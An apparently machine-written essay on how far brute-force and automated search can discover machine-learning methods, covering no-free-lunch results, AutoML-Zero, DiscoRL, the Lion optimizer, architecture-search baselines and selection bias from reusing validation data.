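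Real machine learning problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. If a researcher changes the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0011, the network usually trains about as well as before. Shuffling the scores at random among the learning rates would produce another problem, which the no-free-lunch theorem weights equally, but nobody trains a network whose results vary that erratically. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems if and only if the set contains every such shuffle of each problem and all the problems are equally likely. They conclude that the classes of problems people care about are unlikely to meet this condition. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes their extension to problems of unequal probability, where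 all algorithms perform equally only if each problem is as likely as its own shuffles.

So the theorem doesn't show that search fails on real problems. But it does rule out defending guided search merely on the grounds that the world has structure. Wolpert points out that you can't choose an algorithm just from knowing that the distribution over problems isn't uniform, because the algorithm has to exploit the particular kind of structure those problems have. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also asks what justifies assuming any particular distribution over problems, uniform or otherwise.

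Wolpert compares two scientists who choose from the same list of learning methods. One chooses the method that does best on held-out data, and the other chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible functions they might have to learn, and under common conditions on how errors are counted, the two do equally well on new data. Every search over methods relies on the assumption that methods which have worked on unseen data will tend to keep working. Everyone makes this assumption, since no one would imitate the second scientist. Wolpert notes that scientists argue about most other assumptions in learning but not this one, although it is quite difficult to express mathematically.

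### How few problems suit a given search

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns averages, which leaves open whether an algorithm could do very well on most problems and badly on a few. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, shows that it can't when good candidates are rare. Suppose that k of the N candidates are good, so a random draw succeeds with probability p = k/N. For any fixed search algorithm, the share of problems on which its average chance of success per trial reaches q_min is at most

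p / q_min.

The case of a single good candidate shows why. The chances a proposer gives to the candidates add up to 1, so it can give at most 1,000 of them a chance of 1 in 1,000 or better. If the good candidate could be any one of a million, the proposer has that good a chance of picking it on at most one problem in 1,000. Feedback doesn't change this limit, because the problems cover every possible relationship between the feedback and the target, including misleading ones. An algorithm can have an advantage of b bits over random draws on at most a fraction 2^−b of problems.

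The same bound applies when the problem is fixed and the search strategy varies. At most one strategy in 1,000 offers a 10-bit advantage, so finding one by picking blindly takes about 1,000 attempts or more. Searching blindly for a better strategy therefore shifts the trials to the choice of strategy instead of avoiding them.

Montañez presents the result as an answer to people who dismiss no-free-lunch theorems because real problems aren't uniformly distributed, since favorable problems are few whatever the real distribution is. The count is correct, but it doesn't show how often favorable problems come up. If the same few keep coming up, their scarcity among all possible problems doesn't matter. Montañez agrees that feedback and target are closely linked in many natural settings. Montañez's later thesis, *Why Machine Learning Works* (2017), gives "Dependence" as the one-word explanation,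 meaning that what a searcher has already seen has to carry information about what it hasn't.

### When every step pays

The most useful kind of structure lets a search keep its partial successes. Suppose a method combines five improvements, each of which turns up once in 1,000 trials. If the improvements are worthless until all five are present, a blind search has to find all five in the same trial. The probability of that is (1/1,000)^5, so the search needs 10^15 trials on average.

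If each improvement raises the score by itself, and the search keeps it and builds on it, the first takes about 1,000 trials, the second another 1,000, and so on, for a total of 5,000. (If the five can come in any order, about 2,300 are enough, because any improvement not yet found will do at each step.) The stepwise search takes 200 billion times fewer trials than a search that must find all five at once. If compute grew fivefold every year, it would take about 16 years to make up that difference.

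In general, finding k steps of density q takes k/q trials when each step improves the result on its own, and (1/q)^k when nothing improves until all k are in place. Mixed cases lie in between, and most of the trials go to the largest group of steps that work only together. If two of the five improvements work only as a pair and the other three each help separately, the search needs about 1,003,000 trials, 1,000,000 of them for the pair. Whether a search is feasible therefore depends more on how many steps it must get right before seeing any improvement than on how far the new method is from existing ones.

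Schmidhuber tested stepwise search by looking for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks up to 30. The shortest solution for 30 disks takes more than a billion moves. His system first learned an easier task, writing some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, in about a third of a day on an ordinary computer. It then solved the puzzle within a few more days. Reusing part of the earlier solution made the search about a thousand times faster, a gain of 10 bits.

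The system spent half its time on programs that extended the most recent success and half on new ones, so a useless earlier solution would only have doubled the search time. But Schmidhuber supplied a good deal of insight by choosing an easier task whose solution would help with the harder one, and by including instructions designed for these tasks in the programming language.

### When the steps mislead

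A search can improve step by step only if the scores of nearby algorithms guide it toward better ones. Simulations of self-improving AI sometimes assume this with little discussion. In niplav's *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, a simulated program repeatedly searches nearby algorithms for a better one, and in 9 of 14 runs its ability made at least one sudden jump after the first step. But the scores came from a formula for drawing mountain ranges, which gives neighbouring points similar heights. niplav acknowledges that most real algorithms would probably score zero.

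If intermediate steps score the same as no progress, a guided search needs as many trials as a blind search that must get every step right at once. It can do even worse when the objective is deceptive, meaning that steps toward the goal lower the score while steps that lead nowhere raise it. A search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate will then discard the candidates that could lead to the goal. In machine learning, a new kind of layer might lose to the old one until someone finds an optimizer that suits it, and a search that changes one thing at a time would reject the layer before finding that optimizer.

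Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied deception in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version of the search, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the exit. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends near the exit, and the correct route first led away from it, so robots that started along that route scored lower than robots stuck behind a wall. With this scoring, evolution solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs.

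Novelty search drops the objective. A network scores well if its robot finishes far from where earlier robots finished, whether or not that is near the exit. Dead ends score poorly once a few robots have finished there, so the search spreads through the maze. It found the exit in 39 of 40 runs.

The two versions differed only in what they rewarded, so this is strong evidence that the wrong score can make an otherwise working search fail. It is weaker evidence that a search can succeed without knowledge of its goal. A robot's final position takes two numbers to describe, and the maze walls keep it within a small area. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could leave the maze, novelty search nearly always failed as well. The space of learning algorithms has no such boundary, and two algorithms can differ in endless ways that don't matter. Choosing well which differences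 count as novel requires insight.

### What more machines add

Blind trials divide perfectly among machines, so W machines finish n trials in n/W rounds, where a round is the time one trial takes.

Stepwise search is different because each step starts from the result of the one before. Take the chain of five improvements again, in a fixed order, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial. In every round all the machines look for the next improvement, and W machines find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^W. The expected totals are:

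| Machines | Rounds | Trials run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 53 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 7,900 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 5,000,000 |

The first thousand machines shorten the search more than 600-fold, though they duplicate some discoveries. Beyond ten thousand, extra machines barely shorten it further. A chain of k dependent steps takes at least k rounds no matter how many machines run, so if a trial takes a month, five steps take at least five months.

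Extra machines can reduce the number of rounds only by trying several steps at once, and all of those steps must then be right together. A million machines could look for two improvements together and would find the pair in about 63% of rounds. Finding all five in a single round with the same probability would take 10^15 machines. In this example, each round saved multiplies the number of machines needed by 1,000. Faster chips would shorten each round, which more chips don't do.

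Researchers can also test more candidates on the same machines by stopping bad trials early. In successive halving, they start many candidates on a small amount of training, keep the better half, double the training for those, and repeat. Suppose 512 candidates begin with one hour each. The next stage gives 256 of them two hours each, the third gives 128 of them four hours each, and the last gives the one remaining candidate 512 hours. Each of the ten stages takes 512 machine-hours, even if every run starts from scratch, so the total is 5,120. Training all 512 candidates in full would take 262,144. With that budget, successive halving could screen about 26,000 candidates instead of 512, a gain of 5.7 bits.

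The gain is real only if good candidates perform well early. The first cut will eliminate a method that learns slowly at first but would later overtake the others, and adding more candidates won't bring it back.

Plain successive halving also leaves most machines idle while the slowest run in each stage finishes, because it can't pick the better half until every run is done. Li, Jamieson and colleagues removed this wait in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2020). In their asynchronous version, each machine that becomes free is given a candidate that is in the top half of those that have finished its stage so far and hasn't yet moved up, and trains it to the next stage. If there is no such candidate, the machine starts a new random one at the first stage.

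Some candidates advance by mistake because early on there are few others to compare them with, but accepting these mistakes lets thousands of machines work without waiting for one another. The winner still needs a full training run, so the search takes at least that long even with unlimited machines.

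## What automated searches have found without language models

Researchers can measure how common good learning algorithms are among the candidates by running a search, though nobody can work this out from theory alone. The clearest measurements come from AutoML-Zero, the Google project that evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Its designers fixed very little of the algorithm in advance. Searches for optimizers and reinforcement-learning rules have started with more of the design fixed, and searches over network architectures have started with most of it fixed.

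### Learning algorithms from high-school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represents a learning algorithm as a short program with three parts. Setup prepares the memory, for example by filling in starting weights. Predict takes one example, such as an image given as a list of numbers, and computes an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. To score a program, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs only Predict on validation examples. The program doesn't have to contain a neural network.

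Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices. The researchers chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and matrix products, and excluded derivatives. Most neural networks learn by following the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. An evolved program that learned this way therefore had to calculate the gradient using the basic operations.

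The evolutionary search starts from empty programs. In each cycle, the best of ten randomly picked programs becomes the parent, and a copy of it, usually mutated, replaces the oldest program. A mutation inserts or removes a line, rewrites one of the program's three parts at random, or changes one input, output or constant in a line.

Each trial had to use very little computation. Most tasks were to distinguish two kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, after shrinking each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The system also detected programs that behaved exactly like earlier ones and reused their scores, and it stopped testing weak programs early. These measures let each processor core get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

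### How rare the good programs were

The easiest problem was linear regression, fitting a straight-line relationship between eight inputs and one output. The researchers had already restricted the search to programs of the right length that used only the necessary operations. Among these, about one random program in 10^7 beat a standard hand-written method, a rarity of 23 bits. For other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, or 40 bits.

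At 10,000 programs a second, one core would try 10^7 programs in 17 minutes and 10^12 in about three years. Ten thousand cores would cut the three years to under three hours, so brute force can find surprisingly rare solutions when each trial takes so little compute. But random search found no solutions on nonlinear data.

Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. For the nonlinear tasks, the researchers generated data with a small "teacher" neural network, so they knew a solution existed. When they scored programs on a single task, evolution produced a program with the teacher's formula and weights written into it. When they used 100 tasks with different weights, a program had to learn the weights from examples, and evolution produced code for backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a multilayer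 neural network.

This result is striking, but the researchers had made the search much easier by allowing only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent and by fixing the number of lines in each part. The search still had to put those operations in a working order, which random search couldn't do. But the researchers had already supplied the operations that mattered, which people had taken decades to identify.

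Real and colleagues then removed most of these restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use any of 58 operations, their length could vary, and the data came from real images. The search ran on 10,000 cores, and a five-day run at top speed throughout would have covered about 4 × 10^13 programs.

In 13 of 20 experiments, the winning program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of object types that the search had not used. The researchers then tuned the best program's constants on full-size images. They used as much compute to tune two hand-designed competitors as they had used to find and tune the evolved program. The evolved program classified 84.06% of the test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. It also beat both on three other image collections.

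The evolved program added noise to its input, multiplied two noisy copies of the input together through a matrix of weights, rescaled each gradient to a fixed length, and made its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Removing the summing step lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, far more than removing any other step. All four steps resemble techniques that researchers already used.

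The search space also excluded much of what makes modern networks work. Its programs could not express convolution. They also could not express batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using a whole batch of examples, because they handled one example at a time. The programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately.

### What extra machines bought

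Real and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the search at three sizes, with and without four upgrades: swapping programs between processes, skipping duplicates, adding a second image collection, and dropping weak programs early. The accuracies are for the best program each search found, averaged over repeated searches.

| Processes | Accuracy, basic search | Accuracy, all four upgrades | Upgraded searches that beat a plain neural network |
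|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 53% |

Running the basic search on a hundred times as many machines barely improved its results. With four changes to the search method, ten processes did about as well as a thousand without them. The upgraded search also improved a lot with more machines, so in this experiment extra compute helped mainly when combined with algorithmic insight.

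People also had a lot of work to do after the search finished. Some evolved programs set the learning rate to the length of a vector, which happened to be about right on the shrunken images but could be badly wrong on full-size ones. The researchers had to read the code, find these lines and replace them with constants they could tune.

Evolution was better at adapting a method that already worked. Real and colleagues started some searches from the two-layer network and changed the task. When programs could make only 10 passes through the data, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, a technique practitioners had long used. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. Members of the team also started a 2021 search from the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a 2023 search from a version of Adam.

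### Update rules inside a neural network

A search can adjust the parameters of a neural network that acts as the rule, instead of assembling a rule from symbols. The most successful example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in a game or other environment and learns from rewards. The agent's update rule determines how that experience changes its network. People wrote the standard update rules, including DQN, which trains the agent to estimate future rewards, and PPO, which limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour.

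*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a reinforcement learning rule that was learned on simple tasks such as grid worlds and then transferred to Atari video games. A Google DeepMind team followed with DiscoRL, published in *Nature* (Oh et al., 2025). Its rule is a "meta-network" that receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its targets are useless at first. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment, and the system calculates how to change the meta-network's parameters so that the agents would do better.

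AutoML-Zero got a single score from each trial. DiscoRL gets far more information, because it computes a direction of improvement for every parameter of its learning rule. This requires a rule that can change smoothly, and people have to decide its form in advance.

The released version, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, or about 14 core-years, according to Gaspard (2026) in *GREMLIN*. People designed the 103 games it learned from and decided which inputs the rule received. They also kept some familiar parts, such as having agents estimate the value of future rewards, using a hand-chosen formula to compress large numbers.

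Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL, a learning rule found by automated search, matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. They discovered an earlier version, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games, so its Atari results don't show how well it generalises. Better evidence is that Disco57 also worked on two collections of games it had never encountered. The team then added those collections to the training set to make Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rule improved with more varied environments and more experience.

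Outside DeepMind, results on small tasks have been more mixed. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six such tasks, giving each agent 4 million steps. DQN had the higher average on four and Disco103 on two, including the Atari game Q*bert, where it scored 874 to DQN's 409. These agents were small, read the games' internal state instead of images, and trained for a fiftieth as long as those in DeepMind's Atari tests, so the results are weak evidence about performance at full scale.

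Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, also found that which method scored higher depended on the task. Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77 in a game of catching a ball that never resets, but DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73 on a tracking task. Luo also reversed the catching game's controls partway through training. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when both had the same amount of storage for past experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover faster when DQN was storing more experience from before the change.

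The learned rule, Disco103, may need less tuning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with MAPPO, a form of PPO for several agents, on two tasks. Choosing a better learning rate and exploration setting raised MAPPO's score by 0.06 on one task and 0.12 on the other, but raised Disco103's by less than 0.02 on either. Three of the four confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence is weak.

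In the main experiment, Gaspard tried to find a rule without using human-designed games. The search used sixteen small environments made from random neural networks and took about 616 hours of GPU time. The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested, but scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. Gaspard also relied on an existing method to select the random games, keeping only those on which a variant of DQN could learn something useful. The experiment used less than a hundredth as many steps of experience as Disco57, so it can't show whether more compute would close the gap.

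DeepMind released Disco103's code and parameters, which the outside tests used. But Disco103 hasn't displaced the hand-written rules. Luo names PPO and GRPO, both designed by people, as the kind of objective that language models use in reinforcement learning.

VeLO, a learned optimizer that Google researchers released in 2022, is a more discouraging case. It is itself a neural network, which takes gradients as input and outputs changes to the parameters of the model being trained. The team spent about 4,000 TPU-months training it on thousands of small tasks. They reported that it needed no tuning and beat carefully tuned Adam on most of their test problems. In 2023, Rezk and colleagues tested it independently on a standard set of training tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group. They found that one of its settings did need tuning for each problem, and that it neither consistently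 reached better solutions than competing optimizers nor reduced the training loss faster. VeLO did not come into general use.

### Lion, a search that began with Adam

In 2023, a Google team that included several of the AutoML-Zero researchers searched for an optimizer written as a short program. They fixed everything else about training and filled the initial population with copies of AdamW, the variant of Adam that was the usual choice for large models. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days. The winner, after the researchers had stripped out its redundant lines by hand, was Lion:

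c = β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g

w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λ × w)

m ← β2 × m + (1 − β2) × g

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, w is a parameter, η is the learning rate and λ slowly shrinks the parameters. The values β1 and β2 control how much weight past gradients get. Unusually, the update uses only the sign of c and discards its size, so apart from the shrinkage every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

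The team reported that Lion saved up to fivefold in compute when pre-training image models on a very large private dataset. On language models, Lion performed similarly to Adam or somewhat better. Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and some outside developers adopted it, but it didn't replace AdamW as the default. Optimizer gains also often shrink in larger training runs. Muon, which several developers of large language models adopted from 2024 onwards, was designed by people.

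Lion is probably the best example of a new, compact and useful method found by a search without a language model. But the starting point mattered a lot. The team also tried two million random programs from the same space, and the best of them was clearly worse than AdamW. The search that found Lion started from an optimizer that people had already developed and had to find a few good changes to it. Sign-based updates were also already known.

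### Architecture search and its random baselines

For network architectures, people built so much of the design into the search space that the choice of search method often hardly mattered. Early searches used a lot of compute. Zoph and Le's took between 17,000 and 22,000 days of graphics-processor time (GPU-days), but by the end of 2018 researchers could search for an image classifier in a few GPU-days.

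Most of that saving came from weight sharing. The computer trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then scores each candidate with that network's weights instead of training it separately. DARTS, a method from 2018, also uses gradients to choose between the parts.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much of the success came from these search methods. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but had let it try very few architectures, only one in one case and 24 in another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget close to that of DARTS. They tested one version with asynchronous successive halving, which tried over 700 architectures, and another with weight sharing. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results with published ones.

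| Network | How people found it | Test error | Parameters | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | by hand | 2.31% | 26 million | |
| Shake-Shake | by hand | 2.56% | 26.2 million | |
| AmoebaNet-B | evolution | 2.55% | 2.8 million | 3,150 |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 3.3 million | 2,000 |
| DARTS | gradients | 2.76% | 3.3 million | 5 |
| Random, shared weights | random search | 2.85% | 4.3 million | 9.7 |
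| Random, successive halving | random search | 3.03% | 2.2 million | 9 |
| Earlier random baseline | random search | 3.29% | 3.2 million | 4 |

(PyramidNet's figure is from the best reported run, and the others are averages.) Random search with shared weights came within a tenth of a percentage point of DARTS. The compute-heavy searches found networks that matched Shake-Shake's accuracy with about a ninth to an eighth of the parameters, but AmoebaNet-B used 630 times as much search compute as DARTS for an error only 0.21 points lower.

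Li and Talwalkar got a similar result on a small language-modelling benchmark scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Lower is better. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, DARTS reached 55.7, and Zoph and Le's earlier search had reached 64.0. All of them did worse than a hand-designed version of the LSTM, a type of network from the 1990s, which reached 54.4.

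In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with the average architecture in each method's search space, the expected result of picking one at random without searching. Many methods struggled to beat this average by a significant margin. Tricks in the final training affected reported accuracy more than the choice of architecture did. In the DARTS space, nearly all candidates performed so similarly that the random starting weights could change their ranking. The hand-designed overall layout mattered more than the operations the search chose.

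Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, reached much the same conclusion about leading search algorithms and attributed part of the problem to weight sharing. A candidate's score with shared weights predicted its score after proper training so poorly that it gave the search little useful information.

The networks may still have been good. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends random baselines because a good final network can come from either a well-designed search space or a good search of it, and only the baseline can distinguish the two. If the average candidate is already excellent, most of the insight went into designing the space. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) criticizes the field for missing this point. One group had trained randomly wired networks as a baseline for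 architecture search, but over three quarters of the papers citing that work presented it as evidence that architecture search is effective.

Random search sometimes falls noticeably short of the best available result. The NASBench-101 benchmark includes results for every architecture in its search space, so the best one is known. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 of these architectures reached 93.66% accuracy on average, while the best in the space had 94.18%. A perfect search would remove about 8% of the remaining errors. That's a real improvement, but people had already made the choices that allowed a typical random search to reach 93.66%.

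Some architectures found by automated search became popular. EfficientNet, from 2019, used a hand-written rule to scale up a small network found by search, and it was a common choice for image classification for a few years. Most leading image models later used Transformers, which came from translation research rather than a search.

### Lasting discoveries by searches and by people

Automated search found two activation functions that have lasted especially well, each a one-line change to a network that people had designed. An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to each number between layers. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2017, Google researchers searched over combinations of basic functions and found Swish, which multiplies its input x by a smooth function of x that rises from 0 to 1. Other researchers had already proposed the same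 function by hand, under the name SiLU. Many current language models use descendants of Swish. The 2021 search that began with the Transformer found squared ReLU, which NVIDIA used in its Nemotron-4 language models.

People found several methods that changed machine learning much more than these searches did. Before residual connections, adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse, even on its own training data. In 2015, He and colleagues reasoned that this shouldn't happen, because the extra layers could in principle pass their input along unchanged. They made this easy by adding each block's input to its output, and trained networks with over a hundred layers. Translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences, so in 2014 Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention, which let the network look back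 at individual words. Adam, also from 2014, combined the strengths of two earlier optimizers and added a correction that Kingma and Ba derived mathematically.

Those diagnoses required more than a score. A score would have shown that the deep network was worse, but not that the extra layers were failing at a trivial task.

But human research can be less principled than it looks. Noam Shazeer's 2020 paper on gated linear units compared eight versions of one layer in a Transformer. Five were gated, meaning that they multiply two parts of the layer together. Most of the gated versions did better than the ordinary ones, and one of them, SwiGLU, became standard in models such as Meta's Llama. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU combines gating, a human idea, with the function that Google's search had found.

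Shazeer ran very few trials. Picking the best of eight candidates provides at most 3 bits of information, while AutoML-Zero needed 40 bits to find a good program for some trivial tasks. His progress came mostly from choosing eight candidates that were all worth trying, which he could do without knowing why the best ones worked. So the paper is good evidence that people can make progress without understanding, but poor evidence that a computer could do the same just by running more trials, because Shazeer still needed insight, in the sense of knowing where to look.

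Researchers collectively run a much larger search than any one paper reports. If 10,000 researchers each tried 50 ideas a year for ten years, they would run five million trials (about 22 bits). They would publish mostly the successes, which would make their guesses look better than they were. Even so, five million is far fewer than the trillions of programs that AutoML-Zero could try in a few days. Each human trial uses far more resources and yields far more information, and researchers can build on one another's results, but they also start from far better guesses.

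The comparison is partly unfair to the searches. Residual connections, attention and Adam already existed when most of these searches ran, so finding them again would not have counted as a discovery, and few discoveries of that size may have been left within reach. People have also spent much less time and money on these searches than on human research.

AutoML-Zero partly avoids this problem because it started without the field's discoveries. It could also express the central operation of a residual connection, which is the addition of two vectors. But residual connections help mainly in networks with many layers, and even two layers were hard to evolve in that search space. On tasks small enough to allow trillions of trials, adding the connection would probably not have helped, so selection would not have favored it.

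## Why finite data limits what many trials can show

A search keeps the candidate with the best score, and every score is partly luck because it comes from a finite number of examples. A single candidate's score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the winner of a large search usually has a score that is too high, because luck helped it win. More trials therefore raise the best score even when they don't find a better method.

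### How lucky the winner is

Suppose that 10,000 image classifiers, each trained with a different method, would all get 70% of images right in the long run. Someone scores them on 1,000 images, and their errors are independent. Each score then varies around 70% with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points.

The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The best classifier therefore appears to get about 75.6% right, 5.6 points above its true accuracy. With 100,000 images, the standard deviation is a tenth as large, and the overestimate is only about 0.6 points.

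This excess is the selection bias. Scoring the winner once on separate test data removes this bias from the reported result, but can't show whether one of the 9,999 rejected methods was better.

Real candidates do differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the scores add independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let m be the expected highest of N draws from a standard bell curve, so m is 3.85 for 10,000 candidates. The winner's average lead over a typical candidate is then

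apparent lead = m × √(τ² + σ²)

real lead = m × τ² / √(τ² + σ²).

On average, a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of a method's measured lead is real, where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across methods and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If τ is 1 point and the selection set has 1,000 images, σ is about 1.4 points and about a third of the lead is real.

| Candidates | Apparent lead, 1,000 images | Real lead, 1,000 images | Real lead, 100,000 images |
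|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 points | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |

With 10,000 candidates, using a hundred times as many images raises the real lead from 2.2 to 3.8 points. With the original 1,000 images, the search would need about 60 billion candidates to reach 3.8 points. This is because m grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N), so doubling the winner's lead requires raising the number of candidates to roughly its fourth power.

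The bell curve leaves out an important case, in which the search space contains a rare method far better than the rest. Noise won't hide a method that is 10 points better than 10,000 ordinary ones, since the luckiest of those will score only about 5.6 points above its true level. Among a trillion ordinary methods, though, the luckiest would score about 10 points above its true level and could easily beat the better method. So noise mostly hides small improvements unless the search is enormous.

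### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

These figures depend on the bell curve and on independent errors. A cruder calculation gives a guarantee without either assumption, as long as the examples are independent draws from the population of interest. For one candidate, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on n examples misses its true accuracy by more than ε:

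P(miss by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The chance that at least one of N candidates misses by that much can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is N times this. (This step is the union bound.) Setting the total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N candidates' scores are within ε of their true values. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 8 percentage points with 10^4 candidates and 12.5 with 10^12, so testing a hundred million times as many candidates increases the error bound by only about half.

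The formula also gives the amount of data a search needs. To keep every score within 1 point of its true value, a search over 10^4 candidates needs about 64,000 examples, and a search over 10^12 needs about 157,000. Each doubling of the candidates adds about 3,500 examples. If compute and the number of candidates both grow fivefold a year, the selection set has to grow by about 8,000 examples a year. That many would be easy to collect for many tasks, so the data needed to choose a winner would hardly limit brute force.

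But the bound requires the list of candidates to be fixed before anyone looks at the selection set, as it is in blind search but not in guided search.

### Why adaptive reuse is worse

If 1,000 methods each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, every method has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest scores about 55%. If we then reverse the answers of the methods that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all the methods on each question, the vote gets about 79% of these questions right but would get only 50% of new ones right. This happens because each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines it. Blum and Hardt used an attack of this kind in 2015 to show how someone could climb a competition leaderboard without learning anything.

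Researchers can run into the same problem without intending to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1983 simulation by Freedman, who generated variables unrelated to the outcome, kept those that happened to look significant, and fitted a regression to them using the same data. The regression showed significant relationships. Tuning hyperparameters on one validation set reuses data in the same way, because each choice depends on earlier results from that set.

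The union bound still holds if N counts every candidate that the search might have tried under any possible sequence of scores, but N then grows exponentially with the number of scores. Accuracy on 1,000 examples can take 1,001 values, so 50 scores have 1,001^50 possible histories, and the bound rises to 42 points. After 300 scores, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

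This suggests revealing less to the searcher. If everything the searcher has learned from the selection set fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories. Dwork and colleagues built a "reusable holdout" partly on this idea. The searcher works freely on the training data and uses the holdout only to check whether a result carries over. If the training and holdout figures are close, the searcher learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the procedure returns the holdout figure with carefully chosen random noise added. It can answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as the searcher overfits no more than about n² times.

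The n² also appears in a more general result from an earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which describes an efficient way to answer adaptive questions. The data it needs grows as the square root of the number of questions, so n examples support roughly n² questions. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs by other researchers that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can do better against an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. With 100,000 examples, n² is ten billion, although the exact limit also depends on how accurate the answers must be. A search running at AutoML-Zero's top speed on 10,000 cores would reach that many candidates in under two minutes. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the quadratic limit as a drawback of the reusable holdout, and proposes exploring on one dataset and keeping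 another to confirm finished hypotheses.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that answers each submission with one bit indicating whether it beats the best so far. If 50 submissions produce seven improvements, the positions of those improvements determine the whole transcript of answers. The first submission always counts as an improvement, which leaves about 14 million ways to place the other six. With 5,000 examples, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With a million submissions and still only seven improvements, that limit would be about 9 points. A search can therefore include a great many failed trials, because each reveals very little.

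### When more search predicts worse

In the bell-curve model, trying more candidates never makes the winner worse on average, though the gains keep shrinking. In 1995, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones studied programs that learn if-then rules from examples, and varied how widely the programs searched for each rule. But on many of their real-world datasets, more extensive search produced rules that predicted new cases less accurately, an effect they called oversearching.

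A wider search can lead a learner to choose a worse rule when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a learner ranks rules by raw accuracy. One rule covers 100 training examples and has a true accuracy of 90%. The other rules cover only five examples each and are no better than a coin toss, but each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If the learner looks at ten of these narrow rules, there is a 27% chance that at least one will get a perfect score and be chosen over the good rule. If it looks at 200, the chance is over 99%. Penalising rules that cover few examples reduces this risk, but the risk still grows as the search widens.

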